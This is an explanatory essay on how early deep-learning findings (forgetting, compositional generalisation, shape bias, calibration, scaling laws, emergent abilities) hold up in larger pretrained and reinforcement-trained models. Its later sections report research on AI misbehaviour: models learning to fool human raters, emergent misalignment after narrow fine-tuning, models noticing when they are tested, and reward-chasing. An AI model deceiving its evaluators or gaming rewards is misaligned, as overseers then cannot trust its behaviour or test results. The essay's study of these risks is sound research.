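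Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tested whether larger models and pretraining reduce forgetting. Their networks first learned to tell apart five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer), then learned the other five. In an earlier study, an 18-layer ResNet trained this way lost close to 40 points of accuracy on the first five classes, or about 5 points if stored examples of them were included in the later training. Ramasesh and colleagues used Vision Transformers pretrained on 14 million labelled images and took no measures to prevent forgetting. The model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 points, and the one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point.

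Larger networks forgot less only when they were pretrained. ResNets trained from scratch forgot about as much with 62.6 million weights as with 14 million. Pretrained networks are also better at the first task, so Ramasesh and colleagues fine-tuned them for fewer steps to match the accuracy of the networks trained from scratch, and the pretrained ones still forgot less. One likely reason is that pretrained networks represent different classes more separately, so a change to one class disturbs the others less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the representations of classes from different tasks was 0.47 in a pretrained 101-layer ResNet and 0.91 in one trained from scratch.

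Other evidence on size is mixed. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that network width has a large effect on forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), which reviews the conflicting results, cites evidence that longer training can remove the benefit of size. It argues that the effect of size depends on whether the network learns new features or mostly recombines the ones it has.

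The networks were more prone to forgetting what they had learned in pretraining. Ramasesh and colleagues fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers, then retested them on the roughly 26,000 categories of their pretraining task.

| Network | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 62.6 million weights | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
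| Vision Transformer, 5.7 million weights | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Vision Transformer, 86.7 million weights | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

The same loss would be serious in a language model, because much of its usefulness comes from what it learned in pretraining. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models before and after a further stage of training, on 12 benchmarks. Average scores can hide forgetting, because new correct answers can offset new errors. The researchers therefore counted the questions that each model answered correctly before the further training and wrongly after it, and corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate and generally lower in larger models. Models lost most on questions about culture and factual knowledge, while instruction tuning and reasoning training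 often improved mathematics. A model may still have the knowledge when it answers wrongly. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from a prompt.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, link the remaining forgetting to limited capacity. They cite estimates that a Transformer can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. They pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 tokens per weight, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without losing its English, as long as the loss included a penalty for changing its predictions on text like its earlier training data.

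Developers don't need to store that text, because a language model can generate something similar. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages resembling pretraining text. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, while penalising changes to its predictions on those passages. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on general knowledge tests. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar precaution in fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model. The training mixture included data from the model's original training and answers generated by the unmodified model.

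The way a model is trained also affects how much it forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and found that, for the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) pretrained models with an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss landscape, where small weight changes raise the loss only slightly. These models forgot less after fine-tuning than ordinary models did, although their pretraining loss was no better.

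Early training can also make later learning harder. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained simple image networks first on randomly labelled pictures and then mainly on a real task. Small networks did much worse than if they had started with the real task, while large ones did almost equally well either way. Language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights had a higher final loss on English if the first half of their pretraining had been code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The models that began with English also saw more English overall, so the order of the data may not explain the whole gap. Using samples of the later English text for 30% of the training steps narrowed the gap in the billion-weight models.

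### Combining known parts in new ways

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test of whether networks generalise in the same way. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and the network must translate each command into a series of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. Starting from random weights, Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time.

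"Generalization without Systematicity" (Lake and Baroni, 2018) trained recurrent networks to translate commands into sequences of actions. When the test commands were chosen at random, the best network got 99.8% of them right. When the networks were trained on commands needing up to 22 actions and tested on commands needing 24 to 48, the best got 20.8% right. In another test, the networks saw "jump" only on its own during training but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network got 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" right.

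The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3% accuracy. Training had included examples of left turns combined with other actions, as in "walk left", but no such examples for jumping. The network's internal representations reflected this difference. On a similarity scale where identical directions score 1, "run" scored 0.73 with "look", while "jump" scored no more than 0.15 with any other training command.

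Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules, and that this probably explained part of their need for huge training sets. They proposed training on many related environments or building more structure into the networks. They thought that better starting representations for new words might help on SCAN but not on more general problems.

Pretraining provides such starting representations, among other things. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several sizes of T5 on SCAN and on CFQ, a harder test in which a model turns questions into database queries. CFQ's test questions combine familiar elements in ways that differ as much as possible from those in the training questions.

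| Model | New verb "jump" | Longer sequences | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, from scratch | 1.4% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| T5-small, pretrained | 84.1% | 10.9% | 28.0% |
| T5-base, pretrained | 99.5% | 14.4% | 31.2% |
| T5-11B, pretrained | 98.3% | 2.0% | 40.9% |

Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute similar words for one another, because it gives them similar representations. That would explain why the "jump" test became easy. Pretraining did not help with longer sequences, and the largest model did worst on them.

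Two years later, *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) showed that prompting could solve the length test, using a version of GPT-3 trained on code and changing none of its weights. One prompt had eight examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones, and another had 14 examples of how to translate commands. The model translated the short pieces first and then used those answers to translate the longer ones. For "look around right thrice", for example, it first translated "look right" and then "look around right". This method translated 99.7% of the longer sequences correctly, with 13 errors in the whole test set. With the same translation examples but no splitting, the model scored about 16%, no better than the recurrent networks of 2017.

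The researchers did much of the work by choosing examples that covered the meaning of every SCAN command and supplying the strategy of splitting commands up. The model wrote repeated actions in a shorthand that a short program expanded, so it didn't have to write out long sequences. Even so, 14 examples would teach a network trained from scratch almost nothing. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to more natural sentences and reached 95% on CFQ with examples drawn from about 1% of the training data.

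Fine-tuned models still generalise poorly to longer sequences. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the short SCAN commands, and the models got 11.9% and 18.4% of the long ones right. Reinforcement learning raised the best scores to 23.4% and 22.7%. The same models did much better on CFQ, averaging about 80%. The fine-tuned models' mistakes often reproduced structures common in training, so fine-tuning on short sequences may teach a model to write short sequences. Both models are small and date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

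The original result still holds for networks without broad pretraining. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that Transformers trained only on SCAN fail on longer sequences and new sentence patterns. The paper's own system, which was trained on randomly generated artificial grammars and received SCAN's rules as part of its input, reached 99.6% accuracy. This supports Lake and Baroni's proposal to train on many related environments.

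### Texture and shape

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested many researchers' assumption that image networks recognise objects by their shapes. They used images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin in place of fur. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% on that image, and its next two guesses, a lemur and a black swan, were also wrong.

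Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all those that match either the shape or the texture. It was about 96% for people and about 22% for ResNet-50. Training ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced by the styles of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%, which suggested that networks would need specially altered training data to rely on shape. This network was also more accurate than the original on distorted images but less accurate on ordinary ones. A network trained on both the painting-styled and ordinary images, then fine-tuned on the ordinary ones, was slightly more accurate than the original.

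In 2023, Google researchers reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a Vision Transformer with 22 billion weights. They pretrained it on about four billion images and fine-tuned it on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the data that had led ResNet-50 to rely on texture. Training on ImageNet therefore does not always make a network prefer texture.

It is less clear what increased the shape bias, because ViT-22B differs from ResNet-50 in architecture, size and pretraining data. Varied data is a plausible cause, because web collections contain sketches and paintings in which an object's texture is often missing or misleading. Li and colleagues' distorted photographs suggest that a model with a shape bias close to the human one doesn't necessarily see as people do.

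### Confidence and accuracy

A network that makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 75 right is badly calibrated, because it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had got worse as networks became more accurate. One reason is that a large network can classify all its training examples correctly and then keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident about them, even though its accuracy on new examples no longer improves.

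The same work found a simple remedy, called temperature scaling. A classifier computes a score z_i for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

Temperature scaling divides a network's class scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes whose scores are 3 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.95 when T is 1 and 0.82 when T is 2. Developers choose T on examples held back from training. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

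*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some of the most accurate new image classifiers were also among the best calibrated, whereas the 2017 trend had suggested that larger and more accurate networks would be even more overconfident. Size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the improvement, and architecture seemed to matter a good deal. Every model's calibration still got worse under distribution shift, even after temperature scaling.

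Language models showed a clearer difference in calibration between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was very well calibrated on a multiple-choice knowledge test, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. After post-training, the gap rose to 7.4 points.

The training objectives suggest why. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time in cases that look the same to the model. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7, and with so much new text the model has little chance to memorise individual cases instead. If reinforcement learning gives one point for each correct answer, always choosing that answer averages 0.7 points, while choosing it 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training on that reward therefore pushes the probability towards 1. A reward that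 also scored the model's stated confidence would not have this effect.

### Comparing the five findings

| Finding | Outcome in pretrained models | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small chosen changes fool a network | Persists, and adversarial training helps only partly | Many small effects add up, and attackers can search for new ones |
| A new task erases an old one | Much weaker for tasks learned after pretraining, but pretraining knowledge can still be lost | Representations overlap less, and large models have more spare capacity |
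| Networks cannot combine known parts in new ways | Pretraining solved the new verb, and step-by-step prompting solved longer sequences, but fine-tuning did not | Similar words have similar representations, while fine-tuning on short sequences may favour short answers |
| Image networks prefer texture to shape | Largely reversed in ViT-22B | Probably more varied images, though size and architecture changed too |
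| Accurate networks are overconfident | Reversed in some image models and in GPT-4's base model, but post-training made GPT-4 less calibrated | Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, while a reward for correct answers favours certainty |

Three of these results fit well with the rule that pretraining changes preferences but not worst-case failures. Pretrained models learned to treat "jump" like other verbs, and the largest image models came to rely on shape. But adversarial examples, the clearest kind of worst-case input, are still a problem.

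The length test fits less well. Models' tendency to stop at the lengths seen in training is harder to attribute to a lack of pretraining, because fine-tuned T5 models did worse on longer sequences than the one trained from scratch. Presenting the task to the model differently solved the test. The texture finding is also weaker evidence about networks without pretraining than it seems, since a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on restyled images relied more on shape than texture.

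Forgetting is an effect of further training, not a preference or a response to a worst-case input. Its severity depends on when the model learned something and how much spare capacity it has. A rule about pretraining alone cannot predict calibration either, because GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less well calibrated after post-training.

The claim that worst-case failures persist rests only on adversarial examples. HANS was also designed to make models fail, yet larger pretrained models did considerably better on it. The difference may be that HANS is a fixed set of sentences aimed at particular shortcuts, so a model passes once it stops relying on them, whereas an adversarial search looks for new weaknesses in each network. If so, a finding from a fixed test is less likely to last than one from a search that adapts to the model. This explains the results on HANS and adversarial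 examples better than the original claim does, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuned models still failed SCAN's length test, which is also fixed, in 2026, nine years after Lake and Baroni published it.

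## Forecasting a later model from an earlier one

In the five comparisons, researchers could test early findings on later models that already existed, but a forecaster has to judge which of today's findings will hold for models that nobody has trained yet.

According to an argument from January 2022, growth in scale brings qualitative changes that nobody would predict by extending a trend, but experimental findings often stay true across such changes. The changes it covers include pretraining, which gave networks a better inductive bias.

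### Changes that trends miss

The case for qualitative change rests on four episodes. A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars, and this drop made it practical to learn from large collections of data. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, almost 40 years after someone first proposed the idea. Faster hardware later made deep networks practical, and they replaced translation systems that experts had spent years building by hand.

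In-context learning also appeared with scale. Given a few translations in the prompt, a version of GPT-3 with 100 million weights scored about 5 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones. A version with 400 million weights scored about 25. Grokking is a delayed jump in generalisation. Networks learning small, artificial logic and arithmetic problems fitted all their training examples within 1,000 steps but failed on nearly all new ones until about 100,000 steps.

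These episodes date from about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, so they seem to be getting more frequent, and if that pattern continues, trends will break more often. Four cases recalled from memory are weak evidence for this, because recent events are easier to remember. One reader objected that all four were experimental discoveries, and that nobody had shown conceptual argument to be better at predicting such changes. The reply was that data and argument have different strengths, and that a forecaster should give them roughly equal weight rather than giving data 95%.

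### Findings that carried over

The second claim also rests on examples. Adversarial examples have affected every kind of network since 2013, and adversarial training is still the main partial remedy.

The next example is data efficiency. More and better pretraining data had been reducing the number of task examples needed since about 2016, and the forecast was that a handful would eventually be enough. Reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem fits this forecast well, but longer pretraining made OLMo-1B harder to fine-tune.

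The last example is a 2022 prediction about how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. On a scale where 0 is completely random behaviour and 10 is exactly what the developers intended, the estimate was about 8. The reasoning is that a network learns one of a small set of plausible rules. For example, an image model trained only on American streets might ignore the words on a French road sign, or treat the sign as the American one it most resembles, but it will not respond at random. The estimate assumes that the training data is reasonably varied and that accuracy on familiar inputs is high, at roughly 97% or more for a choice between two answers.

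Later evidence supports the small set of rules better than it supports the 8. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave some answers that fit a recognisably hostile character, rather than becoming erratic. Playing that character is a plausible rule but not the intended one. The persona selection model suggests that the set is small because pretraining has already supplied the characters. The fine-tuning data were narrow, so they don't meet the condition about variety. But OLMo3 had varied pretraining data, and Wen and colleagues still saw it switch between continuing a sequence and doing the sums from one checkpoint to the next.

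If only a few rules are plausible, it should be easy to single out the right one. For example, a model that learns from human ratings of its answers could learn to do what people want or to fool the raters. Three bits of information are enough to identify the intended rule if these are two of eight equally likely rules, but finding it is nearly hopeless if there are countless others.

The bits are hard to get because a successful deception earns the same rating as an honest answer, so no number of ratings alone can separate the two rules. The 2022 argument includes this limitation, and the hope is that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, can supply the missing information.

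Experiments since then suggest that a few bits can be enough. Tan and colleagues found that one sentence in the training prompts changed which of two traits a model carried over to new questions. But a small signal can push a model in either direction, as a little more pretraining text did with OLMo3.

### Bacteria, aliens and economies

Biology offers an encouraging precedent. The phage group, which helped found molecular biology, studied viruses that attack bacteria. Its work led to restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences and made genetic engineering possible, although some biologists had doubted that anything so simple could teach them about complex organisms. Jacques Monod's research on how the bacterium *E. coli* switches its genes on and off also applied far beyond bacteria. Some details didn't carry over. For example, many bacteria have circular genomes, while human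 chromosomes are linear.

Biologists have reason to expect common mechanisms across living things because all of them share ancestors. Neural networks have no such ancestry, but most are trained with gradient descent and, since about 2018, most have used the Transformer architecture.

A commenter on the argument pointed out another difference, which is that the phage researchers already knew a great deal about humans and so had some idea of what to look for. Aliens who had never seen a person and had only *E. coli* to study might conclude that people reproduce by splitting in two and navigate mainly by sensing chemicals. Researchers who study today's models to learn about much more capable ones may be in the aliens' position.

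The objection is a good one, but the aliens would still be right about how DNA encodes proteins, because humans use nearly the same code. They would go wrong when they generalised from what bacteria do rather than from how cells work. The same distinction is useful for networks. "This model prefers shape to texture" describes what one model does, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues' account of how small changes across an input add up to a large change in the output describes how nearly all networks work.

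Economics is a less encouraging comparison than biology. Economies also change in kind as they grow, and a finding from one country often fails in another. One likely reason is that economists can rarely run controlled experiments. Machine-learning researchers can run thousands, but they run them on small models, which makes the experiments less useful for forecasting larger ones. Tice and colleagues could afford only one pretraining run per model, and the largest models cost far more.

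Learned biases make forecasting harder because preferences that come from a network's pretraining data can change when the data do, even if the architecture and size stay the same. For example, models trained on speech to children turned statements into questions better than models trained on Wikipedia. Beren, a researcher who writes about training large models, thinks that much apparent progress in AI comes from choosing data closer to the skills people want. That would explain why some tiny models now outperform huge ones from a few years ago.

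A finding about one model's preferences may therefore no longer hold when the dataset changes, but a finding about how preferences depend on data could still hold. Lovering and colleagues' result is of the second kind, because it gives researchers a measurement they can repeat on each new model before fine-tuning, rather than a claim about which feature a model will use.

### Forecasting the loss

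The most successful numerical forecasts concern pretraining loss, the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. Scaling laws predict this loss from a model's size and the amount of text it reads. A widely used form, from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other constants to small training runs. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. If α is 0.3, a model ten times larger has half as much loss from the term A/N^α. Each further tenfold increase halves what is left, so the same effort brings smaller and smaller gains.

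Beren notes that the only clear laws of this kind relate model size and the amount of data from one fixed source to the loss on that source. They don't cover better data, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, though people often speak of "scaling" as if they did.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the losses of the company's models on code from its internal codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for the newest models. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 0.37 for GPT-3.5 to 0.40 for GPT-4, and is above about 0.45 for the newest models.

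METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models by release date (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the old line at the start of 2026 would have expected a year of progress at the new rate to take about seven years.

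There are several explanations for the break. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the slow years were the anomaly, and the fast months partly make up for them. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

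OpenAI similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI doing the research, though AI has already helped design the most recent models.

The break could also come partly from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter article by thezvi, reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects an artefact. thezvi doubts it but notes that the amount of test data is small. The article also raises a possible problem with tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 20% fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises by 25% even if the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o in 2024, so that change can't explain a break in 2026.

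Lower loss on code may also reflect a greater share of code in the pretraining data. The record doesn't rule this out, and if it is true, the drop in loss would be a poor guide to progress on other kinds of text.

None of this contradicts the scaling laws, which relate loss to size and data, not to dates. To forecast the loss of next year's model, one also has to forecast how much its developer will spend and what its researchers will discover. Unless the 2026 break was a measurement error, it came from spending, discoveries or the choice of data.

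### From loss to test scores

People care about what a model can do, so a loss forecast is useful only if loss predicts ability. Many researchers assume that a task score follows the loss smoothly, for instance as

score = a · exp(c · loss) + b

with a, b and c fitted to small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern or had no trend at all.

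The text used to measure loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on C4, a collection of web text, with models pretrained on RedPajama, a different mixture. With loss measured on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With loss measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models pretrained on C4 seemed to do much better at the same loss. Presumably they were poor at predicting code, which raised their loss without affecting HellaSwag. Switching from C4 to code also reversed which group looked better on a test of answering questions in conversation. OpenAI's record may depend on the choice of text in the same way, since it measures loss on OpenAI's own code.

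Even on the same task, trends could differ between studies. CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that used different architectures and formatting. The models in the second study covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal any trend on BoolQ. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the experiments rather than the models, and Lourie and colleagues expect better methods to remove part of it.

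Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more hopeful. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from the amount of computation, C, used in training:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They then fitted the law to the smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was about 2 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

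This is a good result for a formula with two constants per benchmark, but the setting was favourable. Krajewski and colleagues kept the number of training tokens per weight fixed at 20 and used the same mixture of data for small and large models. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those were noisy. The formula can therefore extend a curve that has begun to rise, but it hasn't been shown to predict when a flat curve will start to rise. A more flexible formula with a built-in bend did slightly worse on average, though it was better on half of the benchmarks.

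### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a flat curve can start to rise without warning. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models below a certain size did no better than chance and larger ones did well, and called these abilities emergent. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps often come from how researchers score the tasks.

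Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time produces a correct answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 70% per token it succeeds 3% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. As per-token accuracy improves steadily, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

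Krajewski and colleagues' law has the same property. If A is 1 and α is 0.3, in invented units, the law gives the following accuracies.

| Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 100 | 78% |

On the first two rows the model seems unable to do the task at all, yet one smooth formula produces the whole column.

Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which some improvements remained sudden whichever measure the researchers used. Krajewski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Du and colleagues that links the breaks to thresholds in the loss. The swings that Wen and colleagues reported in OLMo3 also appeared in the underlying probabilities, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

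OpenAI's account of its own models broadly supports the idea that abilities appear at particular loss thresholds. GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI adds that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. It expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. thezvi points out that this is a correlation, since a company's models improve in many ways at once.

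Whether sudden jumps in ability are products of scoring matters less for forecasting than it seems. Even if they all were, a finer measure would give early warning only to someone who had already thought of the task. Few people were measuring partial progress on in-context learning before GPT-3 made it famous.

### Reinforcement learning as the next change

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss record in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss leaves out everything that happens later, including reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with a capability index that combines many benchmarks.

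| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points across GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below the reasoning models, o1 and o3. The index also rose across three Claude models with nearly equal losses, from 130 to 133 to 140. A forecast from loss alone would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

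Capability and loss have also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in those years, and thezvi concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. In 2026 the loss broke its trend, but two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A better base model that gains less from long reasoning could then look no better than expected on the indices.

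Reinforcement learning at this scale already counts as a qualitative change by the standard of the 2022 argument, because it broke the link between loss and ability that had held for earlier models. Its effects may be less general than those of pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. One benchmark is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if reinforcement learning mostly improves the kinds of task it rewards.

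It is harder to establish whether the biases learned in pretraining survive reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence is indirect, but some of it suggests that they do. Reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged, the pretrained weights tend to determine which ones it changes, and it still favours features that are easy to extract. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the text about well-behaved AI also kept its effect after post-training, but that post-training was much lighter than what leading companies use.

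Kaplan's article adds a comparison from 2026. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, fall as the pretrained model gets larger:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

If reinforcement learning erased what pretraining taught, the size of the pretrained model should matter less. But the comparison is weak because the models differ in more than size. Kaplan also warns that models have become better at noticing when someone is testing them, which could lower the scores without any change in ordinary behaviour.

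Other evidence suggests that some biases do not survive post-training. GPT-4, for example, lost much of its calibration during that stage. Kaplan also warns that a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and that a limit that applied only to pretraining might lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues expect that heavier reinforcement learning could make models less like the characters they learned from text.

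Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that in logistic regression the starting weights matter only if the task data cannot affect them, which suggests how both kinds of evidence could be right. By analogy, reinforcement learning would overwrite a pretrained bias wherever the reward depends on it, as it does with calibration, and leave other biases in place. The analogy is loose, because OpenAI's researchers also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning on narrow tasks, so a reward can change behaviour that it never measures.

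A direct test would take several models that differ only in their pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues' models do, give them all the same heavy reinforcement learning, and compare them on tasks the reward never covered. It would need larger models than theirs, and several pretraining runs for each text to separate the effect of the text from chance.
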